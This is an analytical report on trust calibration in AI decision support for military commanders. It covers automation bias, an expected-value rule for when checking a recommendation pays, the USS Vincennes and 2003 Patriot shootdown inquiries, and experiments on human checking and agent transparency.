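# Trust calibration in AI decision support for military commanders: automation bias and the cost of checking recommendations

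## What trust calibration means and when a check is worth its cost

Trust calibration is the match between how much people rely on a system and how reliable that system is in the situation at hand. Military headquarters use AI decision-support systems, software that analyses data and recommends a classification, a target or a plan, which a human may accept or reject. A commander who accepts a bad recommendation can kill civilians or lose troops. Rejecting a good recommendation, or spending an hour confirming it, can also lose troops because the commander then acts too late. Researchers studied both failures in cockpits, ships and factories long before armies fielded this software, and most of the vocabulary comes from that research.

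### From data to order

An AI decision-support system combines drone video, radar tracks, intercepted signals and position reports from friendly units to produce an output, such as a label on a vehicle, a ranked list of targets or a draft plan. A staff officer reads the output, decides whether to check it, and then forwards, amends or drops it. The commander decides based on what the officer forwards, and an order goes to the unit that will act.

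When the output is a candidate plan, staffs call it a course of action and put it before their commander, usually alongside others. Balis and O'Neill (2022), in *Trust in AI*, a study for the British defence think tank RUSI, see AI as useful for the slow, labour-intensive parts of this planning, as long as humans set the assumptions and define the inputs. They also report a worry that algorithms used early in the process may determine what information people consider without revealing what they left out. A commander cannot recover that information by being careful at the end.

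*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes most military AI decision-support systems as still in research and development, with some now in the field. The current tasks it lists include telling friendly from enemy forces, detecting patterns, routing units, allocating supplies, setting priorities for medical care and generating courses of action. Ukraine's Delta, GisArta and Kropyva pool battlefield sensor data and offer recommendations. The US military's Maven Smart System helps identify targets, and in the 2026 war against Iran it reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days.

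A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon because a person must give the order before anything happens. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target with no further human decision. Many missile-defence systems already work in roughly this way, detecting and destroying incoming missiles while a human supervises and can at most intervene.

Balis and O'Neill think people take too much comfort from the distinction between decision support and autonomous attack. They ask how much more human agency there is in a lethal decision when algorithms have found, sifted and interpreted all the data behind it than in an attack that a machine carries out by itself. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, similarly argues that placing a person in front of a machine does not by itself reduce the risk. Whether human involvement reduces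 it depends on when the people in the chain accept, check or refuse recommendations.

### Trust, reliance and their mismatch

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's 2004 research review, *Trust in automation*. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour that trust influences but does not determine, because workload, self-confidence and time pressure also affect it. An operator may trust a system but have no time to switch it on. Similarly, a tired staff officer may doubt a recommendation but forward it anyway to meet a deadline.

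Lee and See define "calibration" as the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and distrust is trust that falls short of them. For a headquarters, people's behaviour matters more than their attitude, so the definition at the start of this section is based on how far people rely on the system.

Trust that is right on average can still be wrong for a particular task or moment, so Lee and See add two further properties. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Specificity is how closely that trust follows a particular function of the system or a particular moment. For example, a hypothetical classifier might do very well with tanks in open desert and badly with trucks in a town. An officer who trusts it moderately everywhere will check too much in the desert and too little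 in the town. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns commanders about such changes of setting because AI systems tend to fail where conditions differ meaningfully from their training data.

People can base their trust on a system's record, on an understanding of how it works, or on what its designers built it for (Lee and See call these performance, process and purpose). Trust that rests on only one of the three can be fragile. This is a problem for armies because much modern machine learning is opaque even to specialists, which makes it harder to base trust on how a system works. Balis and O'Neill also point out that contact with an adversary is sporadic, so the record from real operations is thin.

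Parasuraman and Riley named the two kinds of bad reliance in 1997. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. For disuse, they cite paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, and many of those false alarms to designers who ignored how rare the event to be detected was. They also used the term "abuse" for automating a job without regard for the effect on the people who remain in it.

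Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy and the stakes warrant. Skitka defines two kinds of resulting error in *Automation*, a report for NASA. People commit an error of commission when they follow an automated directive without verifying it against other available information, or despite information that contradicts it, as when an officer approves a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. They commit an error of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not detect it, as when an officer overlooks a real launcher that the software left unlabelled. Expertise may protect against these errors less than one would hope. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, found that experts as well as novices are prone to complacency, a closely related problem in which people monitor automation poorly while handling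 several tasks, and that simple practice did not cure it.

Algorithm aversion means rejecting automated advice that should have been followed. Kahn and her co-authors note that it can persist even when users have evidence that the algorithm is more reliable than the alternative. They treat it as separate from automation bias rather than as the opposite end of the same scale, because strong automation bias rules out aversion but someone without the bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms.

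### A rule for one recommendation

Suppose a staff officer has one recommendation on the screen and can either forward it or check it first. Ordinary expected-value reasoning gives a rule for the choice. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the advice is wrong
- *d*, the chance that a check catches the error if there is one
- *L*, the loss that catching the error averts
- *c*, the checking cost: staff time, attention and the harm done by delay
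- *f*, the chance of a false rejection, a check that turns down a sound recommendation
- *G*, the value lost through one false rejection

If the officer forwards the recommendation unchecked, the expected loss is *p·L*. A check lowers that to *p·(1 − d)·L*, so it saves *p·d·L*. In return the headquarters pays *c* every time, and in the cases where the advice was sound, which come up with probability 1 − *p*, it also runs the risk of throwing away something good. The officer should therefore check when

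*p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·G*

As an invented example, let *p* be 0.05, *d* 0.8 and *f* 0.1, and let *L* be 100, *c* 2 and *G* 10 in arbitrary units of value. The left side is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4 and the right side is 2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 2.95, so the check is worthwhile. If the system's error rate drops to 2 per cent and nothing else changes, the left side falls to 1.6 and the right side rises to 2.98, so the officer does better to forward the recommendation without checking it. Checking stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls below about 3.7 per cent.

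The error rate is only one way to tip the balance. Starting again from the first example and changing one number at a time gives these limits:

| Quantity | Value in the example | The check stops paying when the value is |
|---|---|---|
| *p*, chance the advice is wrong | 0.05 | below 0.037 |
| *d*, chance a check catches an error | 0.8 | below 0.59 |
| *L*, loss averted | 100 | below about 74 |
| *c*, checking cost | 2 | above 3.05 |
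| *f*, chance of a false rejection | 0.1 | above 0.21 |
| *G*, value lost by a false rejection | 10 | above about 21 |

As the row for *f* shows, a checker who rejects more than about one in five sound recommendations does more harm than good here, however conscientious they are. Kahn's 2025 essay describes how the US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the correct attitude and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch closely and remain responsible for it.

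Two published analyses resemble this rule. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an earlier expected-value analysis, weighs misses and false alarms, their costs and the prior chance of a failure to decide whether a person or a machine should detect failures. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) define a "verification surplus" as the chance of an AI error times the chance of detecting it times the net gain from correcting it, minus the cost of verifying. They leave out false rejections but treat *L* more carefully than the simple rule does, because a worker who catches an error must redo the task, at a cost, and may fail. Similarly, a staff that finds a flaw in a draft plan has averted a bad plan but still has no plan to use, so *L* is smaller than the damage the bad plan would have done.

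### Where the numbers come from

The rule is simple arithmetic, but its inputs are hard to estimate. The accuracy figure in a system's test report can be a very poor guide to *p*, the chance that a particular recommendation is wrong. Suppose 100 of 10,000 radar tracks are hostile, and software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It flags 95 of the hostile tracks, but also 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. A "hostile" label is then wrong 84 per cent of the time, even though the software is 95 per cent accurate overall. Parasuraman and Riley identified the rarity of real threats as a cause of such false alarms.

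There may be no good figure for plans, because a course of action usually includes a guess about what the enemy will do. CSET distinguishes predictions based on physical laws, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about people, for which accurate models and direct data are lacking.

Estimating *p* also requires checks. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher about AI-assisted office work, applies a standard statistical result. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below a threshold, one must audit roughly three divided by that threshold cases and find no errors. For the 3.7 per cent threshold above, that means 80 recommendations of the same kind. In Lijo's own example, where an undetected error takes ten hours to unwind and checking is worthwhile down to an error rate of 0.85 per cent, it means 352. A unit can audit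 that many cases in exercises, but it will struggle to do so for a new enemy in a new place during the first week of a war.

An officer may misjudge *p*. Lijo models checking as a search that eventually finds an error, and calculates the time lost when a worker misjudges the system's error rate. A worwho believes the system errs ten times less often than it does appears to work faster, but loses about 33 minutes per task once the extra errors are counted. One who believes it errs ten times more often than it does loses about 7 minutes. Lijo concludes that it is better to err on the side of suspicion, which seems right for a desk job. However, the model leaves out false rejections and counts a minute of delay as only one minute lost, an assumption that does not hold for a missile crew. Balis and O'Neill observe that in missile defence the risk of responding late will in most cases exceed the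 risk of an occasional accident, so *c* can grow large within seconds and the advantage of suspicion may vanish.

The cost of a check also varies with the type of recommendation. *The Checking Problem* (2026), written about AI in regulated firms, argues that a tool is worth using, even if someone reviews every output, when checking costs much less than producing the output, but not when checking costs nearly as much as deciding. Comparing a vehicle label with a second camera takes little effort, while going through the logistics, timings and assumptions of a plan can take nearly as much work as writing one. When a system produces many plans, these costs add up to a validation burden, the total cost of checking all its recommendations. When a plan contradicts what a commander learned in training, *f* is likely to rise, because a sound plan is then harder to recognise.

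Some officers can also reject a recommendation without fully checking it. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), on verifying the reasoning of AI models, considers a decision-maker who first gets an easily obtained signal of how likely an answer is to be right, and can then accept the answer, reject it or run a strong check. The best policy sets two thresholds and uses the strong check only for answers that fall between them. With the costs of the worked example and a check that never errs, the officer would reject anything less than 20 per cent likely to be sound, accept anything more than 98 per cent likely, and check the rest. The range worth checking narrows quickly as the cost of a check rises. At a cost of 8 instead of 2, it runs only from 80 to 92 per cent.

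All of this applies to advice the system has given, not to errors of omission, where there is no recommendation to check. Guarding against those errors means searching material the system passed over, where the chance of finding anything is usually small and there may be no clear stopping point.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

An officer may therefore be right to forward a recommendation unchecked. In the second worked example, with *p* at 0.02, checking would waste more than it saved. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people make a similar comparison, often without noticing, between the effort of engaging with a task and what they stand to gain. Skipping the check is automation bias only when the officer relies on the system more than its accuracy and the stakes warrant.

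Automation bias is hard to diagnose from the outcome of a strike. At an error rate of 2 per cent, one unchecked recommendation in fifty will be wrong even if every decision to skip the check was sound, so a bad outcome does not prove bias. An officer can also wrongly skip a check and still get a good outcome. To judge the decision, an investigator would need to know what the officer could have known about *p*, how long a check would have taken and what was at stake.

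Skitka's first experiment illustrates how the consequences of an error affect whether a check is worth making. Forty students flew simulated flights with a monitoring aid that gave correct directives 94 per cent of the time. They knew the aid was fallible and that their other instruments were always accurate. On the six occasions when the aid's directive contradicted the instruments, they followed the aid 3.9 times on average, even though they underestimated its accuracy at about 82 per cent. These were errors of commission, and the correct answer was on the same screen. The same behaviour would be indefensible with a real aircraft, but the students were earning course credit and had a demanding tracking task to keep up, so some of them may have judged that a wrong button press did not matter much.

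The size of *L* also depends on whose loss it counts. The staff officer bears the effort of checking, while the consequences of a wrong strike fall mainly on other people. Huang and his co-authors model this gap. Their worker decides how much to verify by weighing personal benefits and drawbacks, but the institution has more to lose from failure. The worker's best choice can leave the institution worse off than it was without AI, even though nobody in the model is biased or misinformed. Near certain thresholds, a small difference in the worker's skill at verification or in the AI's quality switches that choice from checking the output to not checking it at all. A commander who saw staff check diligently last month could therefore be wrong to assume they still do after a software update. Training and incentives can shift those thresholds, and legal duties to verify can remove the officer's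 choice.

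## Two air-defence shootdowns: USS Vincennes in 1988 and Patriot in 2003

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner bound for Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. During the invasion of Iraq in spring 2003, US Army Patriot batteries (ground units that fire missiles at aircraft and at other missiles) destroyed a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The inquiries into these shootdowns complicate the contrast that writers on military AI tend to draw, in which the *Vincennes* illustrates distrust of a machine and Patriot illustrates too much trust in one.

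Both systems applied rules that engineers had written, whereas much of today's target-recognition software uses models trained on data. Investigators could therefore trace an error in either system to a particular rule or setting. The cases are better evidence about crews and their training than about how learned models fail.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the American inquiry. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) combines his report with comments from two superiors, General George Crist of US Central Command and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fogarty's team could compare the crew's memories with tapes from Aegis, the ship's combat system, which used a long-range radar and computers to track each contact and display its position,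 course and speed. The tapes recorded the radar data second by second but not what the captain and his closest advisers did at their consoles, so the inquiry depended on testimony for that.

The *Vincennes* was already fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off. It had opened fire at 0643 Greenwich Mean Time, after a group of boats shot at its helicopter. Its officers had received warnings of Iranian attacks over the 4 July weekend. They also knew that Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, the joint military and civilian airfield from which Flight 655 departed. The flight left 27 minutes late, which made the airline timetable in the operations room less useful.

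The table sets the Aegis record against what the crew said and did. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (GMT) | What Aegis recorded | What the crew said or did |
|---|---|---|
| 0647 | Aircraft 47 miles away, sending a code in the transponder mode that civil aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 0648 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet, climbing | The identification supervisor consults the airline timetable |
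| 0649 | 40 miles, about 4,000 feet | First radio warning, on a military distress frequency |
| 0650 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | "Possible F-14" goes out over the internal voice net; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 0651 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | The captain's air-warfare adviser tells the regional commander that the ship will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 0652 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain holds fire; some operators later recall a descent beginning about now |
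| 0653 | 16 miles and 11,230 feet, then 14 miles and 12,000 feet | Reports of falling altitude reach the adviser |
| 0654 | 10 miles and 12,950 feet at launch, 8 miles and 13,500 feet at impact | The captain orders the launch |

The F-14 report came from an identification friend or foe (IFF) device, which sends out a radio signal and receives a code from the aircraft's transponder. The device picked up replies only from a patch of sky that the supervisor had to move by hand. He selected the airliner as it took off, then did not move the patch for almost 90 seconds as the aircraft flew on. He saw a code in Mode 2, which only military aircraft use, and the ship's intelligence linked that code to Iranian F-14s. Atmospheric conditions that morning carried signals unusually far, and Fogarty thought the device had probably picked up a military aircraft still on the ground.

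Aegis never recorded a Mode 2 reply from Flight 655. The tactical information coordinator, who broadcast track data to the decision-makers, interrogated the aircraft again after hearing "F-14" and got only a reply in Mode 3, the civil mode. He kept treating it as a fighter, which was less unreasonable than it sounds because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode 3. Still, he had run a check and set aside the result.

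The altitude error is harder to excuse. The coordinator passed correct figures until the aircraft was about 15 miles away, then began reporting a descent, although his own readout would have shown the aircraft climbing. Fogarty could not establish why. The coordinator may have called out ranges, which were falling, and colleagues may have mistaken them for altitudes, or he may have confused the two numbers on his screen. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts the data to fit what he already believes is happening. Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. The tapes do contain that figure, but it is the altitude of the wreckage 33 seconds after the missiles hit.

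The air-warfare adviser passed the reported descent on to Captain Will Rogers as fact. The console directly in front of the adviser displayed the aircraft's altitude, and Crist concluded that a quick look would have shown it was climbing. The adviser testified that he had no reason to doubt colleagues he knew to be reliable. Rogers was even less likely to catch the mistake. He left such readouts to operators who were better trained to use them, and he kept his own large display on the gunboats. That display could not show altitude in real time anyway. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after he learned of the possible threat. Crowe estimated that the first report of a descent came only 20 to 30 seconds before that decision.

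It is unclear whether a glance at the console would have saved the aircraft. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles away could still attack, and this one was flying straight at the ship and not answering warnings. Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the information Aegis generated. Crowe is right that a climb would not have proved the aircraft civilian. But looking down at a console takes a second or two, and with 290 lives at stake, even a modest chance of changing the captain's mind made it worth doing.

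One officer did use the data well. At 0651 he saw the altitude slowly rising, jumped up and told Rogers and the adviser that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him, but the warning had no further effect. Aboard the frigate *Sides*, 18 miles away, two sailors thought the contact was a regular airline flight. They remembered telling their tactical action officer, who did not remember hearing it.

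The crew's recent experience may have made them readier to believe that the aircraft was an F-14. In the previous month, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were commercial. At least 1,775 commercial flights passed through the air-traffic centre in Oman in a single week that July. Airliners were common, but ships had rarely found one suspicious enough to challenge.

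### The claim that Aegis identified an airliner

Kahn and colleagues present the *Vincennes* shootdown as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this identification. They take the claim from a 2024 CSET study of automation bias.

The inquiry's evidence contradicts it. In his comments for the US Department of Defense, Crowe pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgment. Its radar operators could not even judge a contact's size. People entered the labels on the screen. One operator entered "unknown, assumed enemy", and three minutes later another tagged the track as an F-14 on the large display. An officer who trusted that display completely would therefore have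 taken the aircraft for an enemy fighter.

Aegis held accurate figures for altitude, speed and transponder code, which fitted an airliner much better than a diving F-14, but the crew did not weigh these figures and reject them. The adviser never looked at them and relied on what a colleague said when he should have relied on the data. Aversion to the system fits only the coordinator's behaviour at all well, since he had contrary data in front of him, and even in his case the medical explanation is that he misperceived it.

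The chain of errors also began with trust in a machine, when the supervisor accepted a code on his device without asking which part of the sky it came from. That is closer to automation bias, and it happened in the same room and within the same seven minutes as the supposed case of distrust.

At the time, the public worried about the machine. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* describes naval leaders who feared for weeks that Aegis would be blamed, until leaks from the inquiry shifted the blame to the crew. The Pentagon's first account followed the crew's version of events. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe initially described an aircraft diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it had been climbing, inside the corridor. Several witnesses sincerely remembered a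 descent, and without the tapes there would have been much less evidence against it.

### Patriot and the Tornado

Patriot crews did far less of the identification themselves. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system as an engineering psychologist for the US Army. He explains that in semi-automatic mode, the computer supports an engagement but an operator must authorise it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic logic from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles "at the edge of space", where a false alarm mattered little compared with a missed warhead. Patriot operates in a lower and more crowded part of the sky, and its automatic mode gave operators few chances to influence an engagement.

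When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step by hand. Operators reported near misses with friendly aircraft, but after the war the Army was pleased with the system and, in Hawley's view, complacent. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he warned against relying on automatic mode. The Army did not heed his advice, which may have influenced his account, though the inquiries support much of it.

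The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF's board of inquiry. At 2348 GMT on 22 March 2003, the Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent, at nearly 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for them. They interrogated the track, got no reply, and fired. Both men in the Tornado died instantly.

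The crew had about one minute to decide, and they complied with their rules of engagement, which allowed them to fire in self-defence. The board describes them as making the decision and launching the missile, so the system did not fire by itself. But the software had wrongly identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered every kind of anti-radiation missile found anywhere in the world, and were so broad that a descending jet fitted them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.

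The crew did check by interrogating the Tornado again, but this could add very little because Patriot had already used the lack of an IFF reply as one of the features for classifying the track as a hostile missile. Neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder will reply. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The airmen had set their switches correctly and had no way of knowing that their IFF was not replying.

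A check that did not depend on the same equipment would have been more useful. Coalition aircraft also used Mode 1, a simpler unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes at this battery. A headquarters with a fuller picture of the airspace might have recognised a returning jet, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew had to relay messages by radio through a neighbouring unit. The crew's remaining option was to hold fire, and the board thought the computer would then probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's flight path changed.

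Waiting could have killed the Patriot crew if the missile had been real, but they had no good way to estimate the chance that it was a false alarm. They had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised on generic threats, with little attention to Iraq's actual weapons or to spotting false alarms. Caplin (2004), the junior defence minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that no single cause was to blame.

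### The F/A-18 and the order to make ready

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready. In principle, this gave a human the final decision to fire.

The second shootdown happened under this arrangement. Electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired once ready, and its missile destroyed the F/A-18. Hawley writes that the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure.

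The obvious check was to ask the batteries for their firing mode or confirm the track before touching the launchers. An operator could also abort a missile in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the director for not doing so. Hawley thought the reprimand was unfair. He thought the board was relying on hindsight when it said there had been enough evidence to stop the missile, and he stressed that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

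The Patriot losses are hard to explain as simple over-trust, because in this case commanders had already stopped trusting the system to fire at the right targets and had added a human step to restrain it. The step failed because an order that sounded like preparation in effect gave permission to fire. A staff that adds human approval to any automated process can make the same mistake if the person giving the approval is unsure what it will trigger.

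### Twenty-three hours of boredom

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory, "How do you establish vigilance at the proper time?" He was thinking of crews who spend 23 hours and 59 minutes bored and the last minute in a panic. Hawley's team studied the problem, and he sums up their findings as three failures by the Army. It had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee automated operations, and had not accepted that supervising a nearly autonomous system is a different job from operating one by hand.

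A crew that controls each step of an engagement has to keep track of the air battle to do its work. A supervisor may have nothing to do for hours and then have to work out what is happening very quickly. Telling people to pay more attention does little if they lack both the expertise to recognise an ambiguous track and the time to resolve it. Hawley argues that the software may be the easiest part to fix.

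In 2003, Patriot units encountered far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles in 30 days, against some 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, there were millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even an extremely small error rate per observation could lead to one or two friendly aircraft being shot down.

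Two of the eleven engagements, or 18 per cent, were mistakes that destroyed friendly aircraft. The sample is tiny and leaves out any false tracks that crews recognised and ignored, but an error rate near that level would justify a fairly demanding check whenever there was time for one. The other nine engagements were against real missiles. The board counted eight of them as successes and the ninth as a probable success, so a crew that had learned to doubt every alarm would also have been dangerous.

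### Two services and two labels

The 2024 CSET study compares Aegis and Patriot as examples of how the Navy and the Army approached automation and training. The inquiries show that the *Vincennes* crew identified the aircraft themselves, using data from Aegis and talking over a crowded voice net, whereas in a Patriot battery the software classified targets and people supervised it. The Navy's errors arose as information passed from the display to the captain, while the Army's were already on the display.

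The two units also differed in local control. Rogers had rewritten his ship's battle organisation for the Gulf and put his best air-warfare officer at his side. This was sensible, but it left a less experienced officer in the post that should have double-checked the reports. The Patriot battery had classification criteria meant for worldwide use. Neither crew was ideally prepared. The *Vincennes* left early for the Gulf and missed two exercises that normally precede that deployment, although it had practised picking out attacking aircraft among ordinary air traffic.

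These two cases do not show that one service had the better method. They happened fifteen years apart, and the *Vincennes* crew had several minutes to decide, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had one. The shootdown that involved more human judgment also killed far more people.

Over-trust describes the Patriot losses better than distrust describes the *Vincennes* shootdown, but the over-trust was mainly institutional. SpaceNews summed up the Defense Science Board's conclusion as too much autonomy for the missile batteries, which is accurate but incomplete. The board also found that the encrypted IFF system, Mode 4, had performed very poorly and that training exercises had shown this before the war. It was puzzled that nobody had mustered the resolve to fix it. Air-defence units also shared far less information than planners assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone".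 A crew in that position had few ways to judge how far to trust its screen, whereas the Army could draw on the near misses of 1991 and years of exercises.

### What changed afterwards

To address the two errors, Fogarty asked the Navy to consider showing altitude on Aegis's large display and to find a way to make the IFF device follow the selected aircraft automatically. Crowe wanted the display to show whether a contact was climbing or descending. These changes would make checking easier, which is a more dependable remedy than asking a frightened crew to be more careful. Fogarty also proposed exercises in which some incoming drones fly like airliners, so that crews would practise holding fire.

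According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Nobody was disciplined. Crist had issued the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to make sure his information was accurate, but Carlucci had it withdrawn after Crowe objected that the errors were not culpable. Crowe was right that a commander in the heat of battle cannot double-check every piece of data, but in this case the adviser had only one piece to check.

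After the loss of the Tornado, the head of RAF Strike Command called for a check after take-off that every aircraft's IFF was replying, and for a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence reported in May 2004 that work on the recommendations was under way. These measures move some of the checking from the missile crew, who have a minute, to airmen and controllers, who have longer.

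The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control of Patriot, supported by new software, displays and training. It acknowledged that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but it expected future wars to bring missiles and aircraft at the same time. Crews would then need to take more time over some tracks while letting the system handle others automatically, all from the same console. In 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army still had not fully grasped how unsuitable Safeguard's level of automation was for the airspace in which Patriot operates.

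## Laboratory experiments on when people check automated advice

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) measured how well people supervise a machine that only occasionally requires them to intervene. They described their results as the first empirical evidence that complacency about automation harms performance. Later experiments tested whether people accept or reject automated recommendations, which is closer to a staff officer's work than watching for failures. Much of this research predates today's language models, and many of the participants were students, online workers or doctors.

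### Steady automation and missed failures

Parasuraman and his co-authors had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the routine missed. In some conditions, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. In another, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes.

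After about 20 minutes, people working with an automated routine of constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people working with one whose reliability changed. When monitoring was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they also had to steer and manage fuel and the routine's constant reliability gave them no reason to check it.

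These experiments provide better evidence that keeping a system's accuracy constant increases automation bias than that raising its accuracy does. Writers often cite them for the second claim. Kahn and colleagues, for example, base it on a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. But automation that varies between high and low accuracy is also less accurate on average, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of consistency. In the 1993 experiment, the constant condition even included a routine with low reliability.

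There are still good reasons to expect a nearly perfect system's rare errors to be harder to catch. An officer who checks recommendations from a system that errs once in 200 cases will, on average, do 200 checks for each error, while other work shows immediate results. The officer also gets little practice in recognising errors.

A third reason is that the more reliable the software is, the more likely it is that a disagreement comes from the officer's own error. Suppose the officer misreads a display once in 50 cases, independently of the software, and there are only two possible labels. If the software errs once in ten cases, it is at fault in about 84 per cent of their disagreements. If it errs once in 200, it is at fault in only about 20 per cent. Deferring to the software is then usually right, but an officer who has learned this will also defer when it is wrong.

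A more reliable system can let fewer errors through even when its users catch a smaller share of them. In another invented example, a system is wrong in 10 per cent of cases and its users catch 80 per cent of the errors, so 2 errors per 100 recommendations get through. A better system is wrong in 1 per cent of cases and its users catch only 30 per cent of the errors, so 0.7 get through. The second system is safer, but its users catch only 0.3 errors per 100 recommendations, compared with 8 for the first, so a commander would be mistaken to still count on their checking as a major safeguard.

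Giving the officer fewer other tasks may not be enough to prevent automation bias. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) found the bias even among people with a single task, contrary to the prevailing view in human-factors research. These tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the advice was hard to verify. A plan is more like a diagnosis than a gauge reading in this respect. Lyell and Coiera cautioned that few studies had reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control group, and later work did not always support their findings. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, neither task complexity nor interruptions affected how often participants followed wrong alerts or missed errors the software had not flagged. Correct alerts, however, greatly reduced prescribing errors.

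### Showing operators the agent's reasoning

If people fail to check because checking is hard, a better display might help. *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested this with participants who directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, a software agent offered a top recommendation and a second choice. In three out of eight missions, the top recommendation was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Participants received messages before each mission, only some of them relevant, and had to work out whether the recommended plan still made sense.

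Each participant completed eight missions at each of three transparency levels. At the lowest level, the screen showed only the plan. The middle level added the agent's reasons, using text and a wheel-shaped graphic to show how factors such as speed, coverage and vehicle capability had influenced the choice. The highest level also marked uncertainties, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

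*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, is the source of the results in the table's second and third columns. The figures for the lowest level come from subtracting the reported gains. The last column is calculated from the second and third.

| What the screen showed | Sound recommendations accepted | Wrong recommendations rejected | Agent error rate above which human review improves on accepting everything |
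|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | about 76% | about 55% | about 30% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | about 16% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | about 12% |

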